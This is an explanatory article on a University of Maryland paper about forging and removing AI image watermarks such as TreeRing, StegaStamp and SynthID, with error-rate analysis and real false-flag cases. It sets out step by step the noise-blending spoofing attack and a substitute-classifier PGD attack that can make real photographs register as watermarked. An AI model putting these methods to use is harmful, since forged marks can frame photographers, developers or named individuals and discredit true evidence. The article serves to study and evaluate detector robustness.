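# Mehrdad Saberi's spoofing attack: making real images register as AI-watermarked

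## What is an AI image watermark, and what does it mean to forge one?

An AI image watermark is a hidden signal that an image generator, or a tool run afterwards, puts into a picture so that a matching detector can later identify where the picture came from. Forging one means making that detector report the signal in an image the watermark's owner never marked, such as an ordinary photograph. In *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, Mehrdad Saberi and six co-authors at the University of Maryland showed that outsiders can do this to a range of published schemes. They posted the paper online on 29 September 2023 and presented it in May 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference.

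A watermark detector checks a picture for one particular owner's signal, not for whether it looks synthetic. A positive result is therefore a claim that the picture came from that owner's generator. Google runs such a system, SynthID, on all the images its models generate. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025.

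### Score, threshold and key

Many watermarking schemes consist of two programs, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder hides a string of bits in an image's pixels, leaving the image nearly unchanged. The decoder returns a string of bits for any image, even one that was never watermarked. Jiang, Zhang and Gong (2023), in *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*, describe a detector that scores an image by the share of its decoded bits that match the owner's string. About half the bits decoded from an unwatermarked image will match by chance.

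The owner therefore needs a threshold well above one half. If the owner picked the string at random, the number of matches *m* for an unmarked image behaves like the number of heads in *n* fair coin tosses, and the chance of a false alarm at threshold τ is

$$2^{-n}\sum_{\tau n < j \le n}\binom{n}{j},$$

where *j* runs over every number of matches that would clear the threshold.

For a 256-bit string and a tolerance of one false alarm in 10,000, Jiang and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.613. Gowal and colleagues point out that fair coin flips are usually a poor model of the individual bits real decoders produce, so they set SynthID's threshold from the scores of a large sample of unmarked images instead.

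Both methods assume that the image under test has nothing to do with the owner's string, which is true of the holiday photograph. If somebody has built the image out of the owner's marked material, the assumption fails and the one-in-10,000 figure no longer applies.

The word "key" has two uses in this literature. In their survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) use "key" only for a secret that determines how the signal is embedded in the image, and call the hidden bits the "message". Saberi and colleagues use "key" for the hidden string itself, which is 64 bits long in their tests of the subtler schemes. In both uses, the owner keeps the key secret and the detector needs it.

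Cao and colleagues define a scheme as unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power and without the key has more than a negligible chance of producing an image that the detector accepts. This standard is demanding because the attacker may know the full algorithm and does not have to learn the key to break the scheme. It may be enough to get someone else's software to apply the key.

### Two ways of being wrong

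Saberi and colleagues write *F* for the distribution of images marked with a particular key, *R* for the distribution of unmarked images, and *D* for a detector that outputs 1 for "watermarked" and 0 for "not watermarked". They then define two error rates:

- evasion error, $e_0 = P_{x\sim F}[D(x)=0]$, the share of marked images that the detector reports as unmarked;
- spoofing error, $e_1 = P_{x\sim R}[D(x)=1]$, the share of unmarked images that it reports as marked.

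Spoofing error is what most of the field calls the false positive rate. An unmarked photograph that happens to score above the threshold counts toward it, even if no attacker has altered the image. A spoofing attack deliberately raises this rate by replacing ordinary unmarked images with doctored ones.

The paper calls evasion error "type I" and spoofing error "type II", which reverses common usage and can confuse readers who compare it with other work. A type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and in watermark detection the null is normally that the image has no watermark. Gowal and colleagues use this null, so a false positive, the error that spoofing causes, is type I. The paper's labels would be correct only if the null were that the image is watermarked. The labels don't affect its results, and the names "evasion" and "spoofing" are clear enough without them.

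Raising the detection threshold can reduce spoofing error but increase evasion error. Suppose a detector gives two marked images the invented scores 0.9 and 0.6, and two unmarked images 0.7 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector identifies both marked images but wrongly flags the unmarked one at 0.7, so evasion error is 0 and spoofing error is one half. With the threshold at 0.8, it flags no unmarked image but misses the marked one at 0.6. No threshold classifies all four images correctly, because one of the unmarked images scores higher than one of the marked ones.

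Saberi and colleagues let the threshold vary and report a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random marked image scores higher than a random unmarked one. The four invented scores make four pairs:

| Marked image | Unmarked image | Marked scores higher? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | no |
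| 0.6 | 0.2 | yes |

Three pairs out of four are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the unmarked images tend to score higher than the marked ones.

If a forger raises the unmarked image's score from 0.2 to 0.8, the marked image at 0.6 scores below both unmarked images, and the AUROC drops to 0.5. The AUROC also drops to 0.5 if nobody forges a mark but someone weakens the one in the highest-scoring marked image, so that its score falls from 0.9 to 0.65. A fall in AUROC therefore shows that an attack has made marked and unmarked images harder to tell apart, but not whether the attack removed marks or forged them. To tell which, one has to know which images the attacker altered.

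AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A company that scans billions of pictures cannot tolerate a false positive rate of 10%, or probably even 1%, so Gowal and colleagues found AUROC too insensitive for their purposes. In one test in *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023), an older scheme, DwtDct, had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.899 on images that nobody had tampered with. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it caught only 24.4% of the marked images.

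### Small changes and large ones

The paper sorts watermarks by how far they move an image. Its yardstick is the ℓ2 distance between a marked image and its unmarked counterpart: subtract one from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. These are the averages Saberi and colleagues report:

| Scheme | How the mark gets in | Average pixel distance | Group |
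|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | neural encoder | 4.19 | low |
| DwtDctSvd | altered frequency coefficients | 5.54 | low |
| DwtDct | altered frequency coefficients | 5.59 | low |
| WatermarkDM | neural encoder | 7.26 | low |
| StegaStamp | neural encoder, built to survive photography | 17.40 | high |
| TreeRing | the generator's starting noise | 117.58 | high |

The raw numbers are hard to interpret on their own. If the images are 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, with brightness running from 0 to 1, then 4.19 means a typical change of about 2 steps on a 255-step scale, while StegaStamp's figure means about 10 steps and TreeRing's about 68. Retouching a photograph by 68 steps at a typical pixel would ruin it, yet people cannot see the TreeRing mark.

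TreeRing puts its watermark in the random noise from which a diffusion model generates an image, rather than retouching the finished image. The model starts from an array of this noise (the initial latent) and cleans it up step by step until a picture emerges. Wen and colleagues take the Fourier transform of the noise, which describes it as a sum of waves, and overwrite a small disc of low-frequency values with a fixed pattern of concentric rings, the key. The model then generates the image as usual. To check an image later, the owner runs the model backwards to estimate the starting noise and measures how far the values inside the disc are from the key. The image counts as watermarked if this distance is below a threshold, rather than above it.

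Different starting noise gives a different picture, so a dog may sit elsewhere in the frame when the same prompt is run with the mark. The pixel distance between the two pictures is very large, but each looks like a normal output of the model, and the user only ever receives one of them. Wen and colleagues checked this with FID, a measure of how far a set of generated images departs statistically from real ones (lower is better). FID rose from 25.29 without the mark to 25.93 with the ring pattern, which they regard as negligible. "High perturbation" therefore refers to the pixel difference between two images and doesn't directly measure what a viewer notices.

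The ranking also depends on how the change to an image is measured. When Saberi and colleagues compared images by the features a neural network extracts from them, rather than by raw pixels, StegaStamp changed the images more than TreeRing did, with a distance of 118.17 against 52.81.

The split exists because of a theorem about removal. "Diffusion purification" adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to clean the noise off, in the hope that the watermark goes with it. For images treated this way, Saberi and colleagues proved that any detector's two errors satisfy

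$$e_0 + e_1 \ge 1 - \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,W}{2\sqrt{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}\right).$$

*W* is the Wasserstein distance between marked and unmarked images, roughly the smallest average distance the images in one group must move to match the other group. The term $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the attacker adds more noise, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. When *W* is small, the right-hand side is close to 1, which is the error total of a coin flip. When *W* is large, the right-hand side is close to 0 and the theorem rules nothing out. Because *W* takes a lot of computation, the paper uses the average pixel distance instead, which may be larger than *W* but is never smaller.

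The theorem bounds the sum of the errors, including spoofing error, but it doesn't determine which of them grows or show how to forge a watermark. In the experiments, purification mostly lowered the scores of marked images and did not consistently raise those of unmarked ones. This makes sense because marked images occupy a tiny region of the space of possible images, and an undirected change to a photograph is unlikely to move it there. A forger needs some information about where that region is.

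### What a forger can get hold of

That information can come from the watermarking tool, from images that already carry the mark, or from the detector. Papers differ a good deal on which of these the attacker can access, and "black-box" can refer to more than one kind of access.

Anyone who can request images from a generator that watermarks its output can use the watermarking tool without seeing its code or key. Saberi's spoofing attack, which blends watermarked noise into a clean image, needs only this access. A text-to-image service marks only the images it generates, but a stand-alone encoder marks any image a user supplies, so an attacker can use it to watermark a real image directly. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) tested a strong version of this access, in which the attacker could run the encoder with another person's identity as the message. The detector named the innocent person in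 all 1,000 images. The paper proposes controlling who may use the encoder and key, and requiring independent evidence before anyone relies on an attribution.

An attacker can collect marked images without dealing with the owner. For the paper's other attack, which trains a substitute for the detector, Saberi and colleagues suggest gathering marked examples from the internet. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues that attackers often cannot get enough marked samples for a different forgery method, which averages many of them. That seems right for a small or private generator. It is less convincing for a service with billions of outputs in circulation, though the attacker still has to know which pictures came from it. Some later attacks need far fewer marked images. The threat model in *SemBind* (2026), for example, assumes the forger can prompt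 the generator and has at least one marked image.

An attacker may also query the detector by submitting an image, getting back "watermarked" or "not watermarked", changing the image and trying again. Jiang and colleagues showed that a few dozen such answers can be enough to *evade* detection with a small change to the image. Forgery may be harder this way. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) found that, for text watermarks, yes-or-no answers left forgery at chance level, while full access to the detector's workings raised its success to as much as 79% on one scheme. These results may not apply to images, since an attacker can adjust pixels far more finely than words.

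Watermark owners have tended to guard the detector most closely. In October 2025, Google offered SynthID's checking service only to trusted testers, while the generators that apply the mark were open to the public. Restricting access helps against attackers who learn by querying the detector, but neither attack in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* needs to query it to construct the altered images.

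## How did the paper make unmarked images register as watermarked?

*Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* describes two attacks that can raise an unmarked image's watermark score. The first, called "spoofing" in the paper, blends watermarked noise into a clean image and uses no model to stand in for the detector. The second trains a classifier as a stand-in, then computes small pixel changes that fool the classifier and often the detector too. Saberi and colleagues present this second attack mainly as a way to remove watermarks, but they report in an appendix that it also pushes unmarked images towards "watermarked".

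### Blending in watermarked noise

The spoofing attack starts with a clean image *x*, a watermarking tool *W* and a mixing parameter α. It then goes as follows:

1. Generate an image of random noise, *z*, the same size as *x*.
2. Subtract the smallest value in *z* and divide by the largest, so that the noise runs from 0 to 1.
3. Watermark the noise, which gives *w* = *W*(*z*).
4. Scale the watermarked noise down by α, and dim the clean image to make room for it.
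5. Add the two together.

As a formula, the spoofed image is

$$x' = \gamma x + \alpha w, \qquad \gamma = 1 - \alpha\max(w).$$

The factor γ keeps every pixel at or below full brightness. The noise has to be scaled down before it is added to the photograph, because if it still reached 1, γ would be zero and the photograph would vanish.

The paper's description leaves α open, so take 0.3 as an invented value. Suppose one pixel of the photograph has a brightness of 0.80. The noise pixel in the same place was 0.50 before watermarking and 0.52 after it, and the brightest noise pixel is 1. Then γ is 0.7, and the spoofed pixel is

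$$0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.52 = 0.716.$$

Without the watermark, the pixel value would have been 0.710. The tool changed it by 0.02, about 5 steps on a 255-step scale, and 0.006 of that change, about 1.5 steps, remains. The attacker doesn't need to know how large the change was or which pixels received it.

This degrades the photograph. The pixel in the example has moved by 21 steps, mostly because of the dimming. If all the noise comes from one Gaussian distribution and the image is 256 by 256 pixels in colour, α = 0.3 reduces the photograph's contrast by 30% and adds grain of about 9 steps. Most viewers would probably notice. A smaller α hides the noise better but weakens the mark in the same proportion. Saberi and colleagues give image-quality scores for their purification attack but not for the spoofed pictures, so it's hard to say how good the forgeries are.

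### Why the mark survives the blend

Consider the simplest kind of watermark, in which the tool adds the same pattern *p* to every image. The detector multiplies an image by *p*, pixel by pixel, and adds up the results. For a blended picture this score is

$$\gamma\langle x,p\rangle + \alpha\langle z,p\rangle + \alpha\langle p,p\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for that multiply-and-add operation. Neither the photograph nor the original noise has anything to do with *p*, so the first two terms usually come out small (assuming the pattern averages to zero). The third is α times the score of a full-strength mark. With α at 0.3, the picture will tend to pass any threshold well below 30% of full strength.

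Owners have good reason to accept weakened marks, because people compress, crop and re-photograph pictures, and a detector that required a perfect signal would miss most of them. The neural schemes are more complicated than this sum, but their designers train them towards the same goal. For a decoder that can read a mark through heavy distortion, a photograph laid over marked noise is one more distortion, so the robustness that makes marks hard to remove also helps the forger.

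The sum also depends on *p* being the same for every image. If a tool adapts its pattern to the picture, the pattern it adds to noise may differ from the one its detector checks for in a photograph. RivaGAN adapts its pattern this way, which may be why it resisted the attack best, though the paper doesn't test that explanation.

The third step is different for TreeRing because it has no encoder that accepts a finished image. Saberi and colleagues gave the generator their noise images with the prompt "a noisy image", and it produced noise-like pictures with the ring pattern in their initial latents. They then blended these into clean images as before. The sum above doesn't explain why the rings survive blending, because they are not a pattern added to pixels. Saberi and colleagues note only that the signatures in the noise help the detector flag the blended image.

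Blending watermarked noise into a photograph is useful when the attacker cannot watermark the photograph directly, either because the service only generates images or because it screens uploads and would reject the obscene image that the attacker wants to attribute to it. A request for an image of noise looks harmless. Only the size of the noise image depends on the photograph, so the attacker could in principle reuse one watermarked noise image for many forgeries.

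### How well the blending worked

Saberi and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also randomly cropped images to 200 by 200 pixels, enlarged them back to 256 by 256, and rotated them by up to 30 degrees in either direction. They report the results as ROC curves, which plot the share of watermarked images detected against the share of unmarked images wrongly flagged as the detection threshold changes.

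The attack lowered AUROC for every scheme tested, along with the share of marked images detected at low false positive rates. RivaGAN resisted the attack best, but some of its spoofed images still passed as marked at those rates. Real services operate at low false positive rates, and a drop in detection there means that some spoofed images score about as high as genuinely marked ones.

The paper doesn't report the share of spoofed photographs that clear the owner's fixed threshold, which is the number that would matter to someone falsely accused. This omission limits what the curves can establish.

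The cropping and rotation also complicate the comparison, because they can damage genuine marks. An, Ding, Rabbani and colleagues (2024) measured this in *WAVES*, a benchmark of 26 attacks on image watermarks. At a threshold that allowed 0.1% false positives, rotations of 9 to 45 degrees cut the average share of marked images detected to 37.5% for TreeRing and 35.7% for StegaStamp. Some of the overlap in Saberi's curves may therefore come from marked images scoring lower, as well as spoofed ones scoring higher. It is still believable that spoofing raises scores, given how simple the mechanism is, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

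### Training a substitute for the detector

The substitute-classifier attack takes more preparation but alters the picture much less. For each of the two high-perturbation schemes, StegaStamp and TreeRing, Saberi and colleagues assembled 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images. They trained a ResNet-18, a small and widely used image classifier, to tell the two groups apart. After ten passes through the data, it classified more than 99.8% of the held-out validation images correctly.

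The attacker can inspect this classifier completely, which is not true of the owner's detector. The next step is projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of fooling a neural network. Each round works out which direction to nudge every pixel so that the classifier moves towards the wrong answer, takes a small step that way, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed too far:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_k - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x_k), y)\big).$$

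Here *f* is the substitute classifier, *y* is the false label the attacker wants, and *L* measures how far the classifier's output is from that label. The step size is η, and Π keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The attacker sets *y* to "unmarked" to remove a watermark, or starts from a clean image and sets *y* to "watermarked" to forge one.

The paper uses 300 rounds with steps of 0.05ε. At a budget of 2/255, no pixel may change by more than two brightness levels, compared with 21 for the pixel in the blending example.

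Saberi and colleagues call it interesting that pixel changes computed against one network also fooled another, since this isn't guaranteed. They noticed that the changes for a given watermark looked similar across images, so they started each attack from the pattern found for the previous image. Adding random noise to the StegaStamp training images also made the changes more effective against the other network. For TreeRing, the attack worked on pictures generated from varied web captions, although the classifier's training pictures all came from prompts of the form "a photo of a" followed by an object's name.

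TreeRing's AUROC fell to 0.14 at a budget of 2/255, so in about 86% of pairs the attacked unmarked image scored higher than the attacked marked one. StegaStamp was much more resistant. Its AUROC fell to chance only at 12/255, where the changes may be visible, according to the paper.

Saberi and colleagues then checked whether an owner could undo the damage by processing images before running the detector. They tried blurring, JPEG compression and diffusion purification, here as a repair rather than an attack. The AUROC values were:

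| Scheme | Pixel budget | No processing | Light blur | Heavy blur | JPEG | Purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 4/255 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.879 |
| StegaStamp | 8/255 | 0.923 | 0.838 | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.703 |
| StegaStamp | 12/255 | 0.492 | 0.424 | 0.341 | 0.496 | 0.566 |
| TreeRing | 4/255 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.891 |
| TreeRing | 8/255 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.531 |
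| TreeRing | 12/255 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.074 |

Blurring and compression hardly improved TreeRing's score. Purification raised it from 0.035 to 0.891 at the smallest budget, not far below the 0.976 that the same purification leaves on unattacked images. At 8/255, purification raised it only to the level of random guessing, and at 12/255 it barely helped.

Purification made StegaStamp detection worse at the two smaller budgets, because it erases part of the genuine mark along with the attack. An owner who purified every upload would gain some protection for the other scheme but weaken detection for StegaStamp.

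### Does the substitute attack work on real photographs?

According to the appendix that reports these figures, the attack raises the scores of unmarked images as well as lowering those of marked ones. TreeRing's AUROC of nearly zero doesn't prove that almost any clean picture can pass as watermarked, because AUROC measures only which group scores higher.

Suppose a detector flags any image in which at least 80% of the decoded bits match the owner's string. An attack lowers the match rate of every watermarked image from 95% to 40% and raises that of every unmarked image from 50% to 60%. Every unmarked image now has a higher match rate than every watermarked one, so AUROC is 0, but the detector flags none of them. AUROC would be 0 even if the unmarked images had stayed at 50%.

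For the TreeRing tests, Saberi and colleagues made the unmarked images with the same generator as the watermarked ones, using ordinary random noise in place of the ring key, so none were real photographs. The StegaStamp tests used real ImageNet photographs, but the lowest AUROC without further processing was 0.492, which removing the marks could produce by itself. Neither result shows how many real photographs crossed a detection threshold.

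*WAVES* tested the question more directly. Its team, also mostly at the University of Maryland, included TreeRing's lead designer, Yuxin Wen. An and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models as substitutes for the detector and ran PGD against them at four budgets from 2/255 to 8/255. When the marked and unmarked training images both came from the victim generator, the attack removed TreeRing marks well. Averaged over the four budgets, the true detector caught only 49.9% of marked images after the attack, at a 0.1% false positive rate. But the same method failed to add a mark to unmarked images, even at the strongest setting.

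To find out why, they looked at the starting noise that TreeRing's detector recovers from an image. The attack had erased the rings, but it had also disturbed the values around them, and the average change inside the ring area was only about twice that outside it. Such an imprecise change can erase a mark, but adding one requires setting particular values correctly.

This finding and Saberi's near-zero AUROC can both be true. An attack could leave marked images even further from TreeRing's key than ordinary pictures are, which would reverse the ranking even if no forgery succeeded. The unmarked images' scores would be enough to show whether that happened in Saberi's tests, but the AUROC figures don't include them.

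The two papers' results differ more sharply when the unmarked training images are photographs. Saberi and colleagues report that the TreeRing attack worked equally well whether these images were generated or came from ImageNet. An and colleagues also trained on 7,500 marked pictures and 7,500 ImageNet photographs, but the detector still caught essentially every marked image after their attack. They suspect that their classifier had learned to tell photographs from generated pictures and had largely ignored the watermark. Its validation accuracy of nearly 100% doesn't rule this out, because either difference would be enough to separate the two sets of images.

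The disagreement matters in practice because a company that watermarks all its output gives outsiders no unmarked images from the same generator, so photographs are the obvious replacement.

*WAVES* is inconclusive because its version of PGD was much weaker than Saberi's. It took 50 steps of 0.01ε, so a pixel that started at its original value could move by at most half the nominal budget. Saberi's 300 steps of 0.05ε could cover the whole budget fifteen times. Even so, half of 8/255 is twice the 2/255 at which Saberi reversed TreeRing's ranking, and the weaker PGD removed marks in the benchmark's own tests. Rerunning the test with the longer optimisation and counting how many photographs cross a fixed threshold would do much to settle the question.

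An and colleagues also tried to make one user's images register as another's. They trained a substitute model on images carrying one or the other user's watermark, then altered the first user's images to look like the second's. With 100 users in the system and the largest attack budget, the detector attributed 0.7% of the altered images to the intended user, about the same as the 1% expected from random guessing. They still see this as a potential direction for future attacks.

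*WAVES* uses "spoofing attack" to mean adding a watermark through a substitute classifier, whereas Saberi and colleagues use "spoofing" to mean noise blending. The benchmark's 26 attacks do not include noise blending, so its negative result is not evidence against that method.

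## Why is a false accusation a different danger from a missed fake?

A watermark detector that misses an AI-generated picture leaves the viewer knowing little more than before. But if it flags a real photograph as AI-generated, the viewer gains a false reason to disbelieve the photograph, apparently backed by the company that runs the detector. The two errors also harm different people.

### Who a forged mark harms

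*Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* names one victim of spoofing, the developer of the image generator. If an attacker makes an obscene real picture register as watermarked, people may conclude from the developer's own detector that its model produced the picture, and the developer loses trust and money. A missed fake harms the developer less, because nobody can trace the picture to its model.

The person who took or posted the picture may also suffer. After Google's chatbot Gemini flagged one of his own pictures, the photographer Georg Berg warned Google of ruined reputations, stock agencies that reject the work, and platforms that automatically hide it (Berg 2026, *Novel Vulnerability Report*). If a watermark also encodes which user made an image, as in the *Beyond Bit Matching* test, a forger can frame a particular person.

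A forged mark can also lead the public to dismiss true evidence. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain once people know how convincing fakes can be. Someone caught on camera can call the recording a fake, and some people will believe it. Spoofing would increase this advantage, because a politician who wants to disown a real photograph could put a forged mark in the circulating copy and invite reporters to check it. Saberi and colleagues cite a 2019 article by Chesney and Citron, but only on dangers such as election manipulation.

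Forgers can only alter copies, so a photographer who kept the original can show that it has no mark. But the accuser can reply that the photographer removed the mark, which is plausible because researchers have shown that many marks are easy to remove. A camera's raw file would be harder to dismiss, but the person in the picture rarely has it.

### Why people trust a positive result

According to Google's Gemini help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a detected SynthID mark means that Google's AI made or edited all or part of the picture. If Gemini finds no mark, another company's AI may still have made the picture. Google also warns that a mark can become undetectable after many alterations.

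Fact-checkers also treat a watermark as strong evidence that an image is AI-made. Schenk, in *Warning*, an article on the fact-checking site Lead Stories, calls the presence of a mark, unlike its absence, a very strong indicator of whether AI was used. TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes how Snopes used a SynthID mark to debunk a viral picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) concludes from a mark that someone made the picture of the British home secretary with OpenAI's tools. Both conclusions are probably right, but the reasoning behind them only works if marks are hard to forge.

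People trust a detected watermark as evidence that an image is AI-generated, and forgery weakens that evidence. Removal attacks weaken the evidence from a missing watermark, which people already treat with caution.

Far more people can run these checks now than when Saberi's paper appeared. Google added them to the Gemini app in November 2025 (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*) and opened a stand-alone detector to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). *Google opens SynthID detector* (The News International, 2026) lists OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as partners whose output the site can also identify, and Romero (2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*) reports that Apple's models will follow.

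Google said at the launch that more than 180 billion items carried the mark, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). A year earlier, it had reported more than ten billion images and video frames. Google also said it was already receiving a million verification requests a day, according to BriefTea's *Real or AI?*. If all of those were for unmarked images and the detector wrongly flagged one in 10,000, there would be 100 false accusations a day, even without an attacker.

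### How forgery changes the odds

Owners measure a false positive rate on ordinary images, but a forger doesn't submit ordinary images. A worked example shows how much this matters.

Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. At about that rate, 1,000 disputed pictures would include 250 AI-made pictures and 750 real photographs. The remaining numbers in this example are invented. If 200 of the AI-made pictures carry one owner's watermark and the detector catches 90% of those, it catches 180. If it also wrongly flags one ordinary unmarked picture in 10,000, it would falsely flag less than a tenth of a picture in this set, on average.

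Suppose that in a removal attack, someone strips the marks from 100 of the 200 marked pictures. In a separate forgery attack, someone doctors 150 of the real photographs, and 90 of them (60%) pass as marked.

| Situation | AI-made share of flagged pictures | AI-made share of unflagged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.96% | 8.5% |
| Removal | 99.9% | 17.6% |
| Forgery | 66.7% | 9.6% |

Removing watermarks doubles the share of AI-made pictures among the unflagged ones, but a flag remains almost as trustworthy as before. Forging them on real photographs makes one in three flagged pictures a real photograph, while barely changing the mix of unflagged pictures.

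The false positive rate across all unmarked pictures is

$$(1-a)f + as,$$

where *f* is the rate on ordinary images, *a* is the share of unmarked pictures that forgers have doctored, and *s* is the share of doctored pictures that pass as marked. In the example, *a* is 150 out of 800, so the rate is about 11%, more than 1,000 times the owner's figure. Cutting *f* to zero would lower it by less than 0.01 percentage points. Even if forgers doctored only one unmarked picture in 6,000, forged flags would be as common as accidental ones.

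The number to worry about is therefore *s*, which Saberi and colleagues don't report for a fixed threshold. Forgers will also concentrate on photographs that somebody badly wants to discredit, so a flag on one of those deserves less trust than the average in the table.

### Does watermarking provide "zero information"?

Soheil Feizi, one of Saberi's co-authors, made a much stronger claim in October 2023. Tech Brew's *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?* quotes his answer to people who say that even an unreliable watermark provides some information: "it actually provides zero information."

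The paper's error rates make this claim easy to test. A detector's answer carries no information if it flags marked and unmarked images equally often. It flags a share $1-e_0$ of marked images and a share $e_1$ of unmarked ones, so the claim is true only if

$$e_0 + e_1 = 1.$$

In the forgery example, $e_0$ is 0.10 and $e_1$ is about 0.11, so a flag is still eight times as likely on a marked picture as on an unmarked one. A flag would carry no information only if forgers got 90% of all unmarked pictures flagged, and they never handle most of those pictures. Feizi's claim is closer to the truth for a single picture that a capable opponent has had the motive and opportunity to alter.

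A flag can be strong evidence that an image is marked even when the detector's two error rates add up to nearly 1. Suppose watermark removal makes the detector miss 90% of marked images, while it wrongly flags one unmarked image in 10,000. The error rates add up to 0.9001, but a flag is still 1,000 times as likely on a marked image as on an unmarked one.

The paper's theorem on diffusion purification may seem to support Feizi, because it sets a minimum for $e_0+e_1$. Saberi and colleagues often use a purification level of 0.2, which means adding the noise of the first fifth of the diffusion model's steps. With the noise schedule they use to plot the theorem, and assuming 1,000 steps, $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.68, and the theorem becomes

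$$e_0 + e_1 \ge 1 - \mathrm{erf}(0.515\,W).$$

The minimum is about 0.47 when *W*, the distance between marked and unmarked images, is 1. It falls to 0.14 when *W* is 2 and to less than 0.01 when *W* is 4.

These are small distances. RivaGAN changes pixels least of the schemes in the paper's comparison, and even it averages a distance of 4.19. If *W* were that large, the theorem would guarantee a minimum total error of only about 0.002. The true *W* may be smaller, which would raise that minimum.

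In the experiments, the watermarks did much worse than the theorem requires. At level 0.2, purification cut AUROC to 0.54 for DwtDct, 0.56 for DwtDctSvd, 0.62 for RivaGAN and 0.64 for WatermarkDM. Feizi told Tech Brew that subtle marks like these would never become reliable. The results on these four schemes support his claim for catching people who try to evade detection.

But purification removes marks and doesn't reliably create them. Like removal in the table above, it makes a missing mark weaker evidence that an image is real, while a detected mark remains nearly as strong evidence that the image is AI-generated. Only forgery, or a detector that wrongly finds marks in real pictures, could make a positive result worthless.

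### False flags in use

Two weeks after Google opened its detector to everyone, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests Google found something to correct. The denials alone don't prove that AI wasn't used, since people don't always know what an app has done to their photographs, and Full Fact called the images only "apparently real".

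Berg reported his case in February 2026 to Google's AI VRP, a programme that rewards people for finding security flaws in the company's AI products. He had taken a photograph on a Canon camera as a RAW file (unprocessed sensor data), then adjusted the exposure and edited selected areas in Adobe Lightroom without generative tools. When he uploaded the result to Gemini, the response was that Google's AI had edited or generated "most or all" of the image.

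The file also had Content Credentials, a signed record of its editing history, which supported his account. Berg proposed that Google check this record before labelling a picture as AI-made. He says the programme rejected the idea.

Berg's report calls the problem "systemic" but documents only one photograph. He thinks the detector mistook sharp textures and the edges of his edits for signs of AI. He bases this partly on Gemini's replies in the chat, but a chatbot is not a reliable source on how a separate detector works.

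The explanation would fit a classifier better, since classifiers check for signs that a picture is synthetic rather than for one owner's signal. The chief executive of ZeroGPT, which sells a classifier, told NewsGuard that unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can cause false flags, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. Unusual textures could still cause false positives in a watermark decoder, but one photograph isn't enough evidence that they do.

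The error may also have come from Gemini. Schenk found that when users checked several files in one chat, Gemini kept repeating its result for the first. It would report a real photograph as watermarked if the first file was AI-generated, and an AI-generated one as unwatermarked if the first was real. Google told Lead Stories in July 2026 that it had fixed the problem. It is unknown whether the problem affected Berg's chat five months earlier.

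The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes another confusing case from January 2026, after the White House posted a doctored photograph showing the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Gemini first reported that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in it, and The Intercept published a story saying so. When the reporters asked again, Gemini called the picture authentic without mentioning SynthID. The third time, it reported that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had not made the picture. The White House didn't dispute that the picture was doctored, but The Intercept couldn't establish whether the first answer was a false positive or the third a missed mark.

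Nobody has shown that an attacker caused either the politicians' flags or Berg's. They are evidence that real people face false accusations because of the detector or the software around it, not that anyone is forging SynthID marks in public. An accidental false flag can still damage someone's reputation as much as a forged one, and the person accused may be unable to tell which it was.

### Real photographs with genuine marks

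A detector can be right to flag a real photograph. Google's AI editing tools can also add SynthID marks, which is why the company's wording covers pictures that its AI "created or edited". If someone photographs a protest and uses one of these tools to remove a lamp post, the result may carry a genuine mark. A viewer who reads "made or edited with AI" as "fake" could then wrongly conclude that the protest never happened.

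A researcher who tests a detector on photographs and counts every flag as a false positive will make the detector look worse than it is if some of the photographs were watermarked by an AI editor. The detector's owner will undercount false positives if it assumes that every flagged photograph passed through its editor. The original file and its editing history can help separate edited photographs from false positives.

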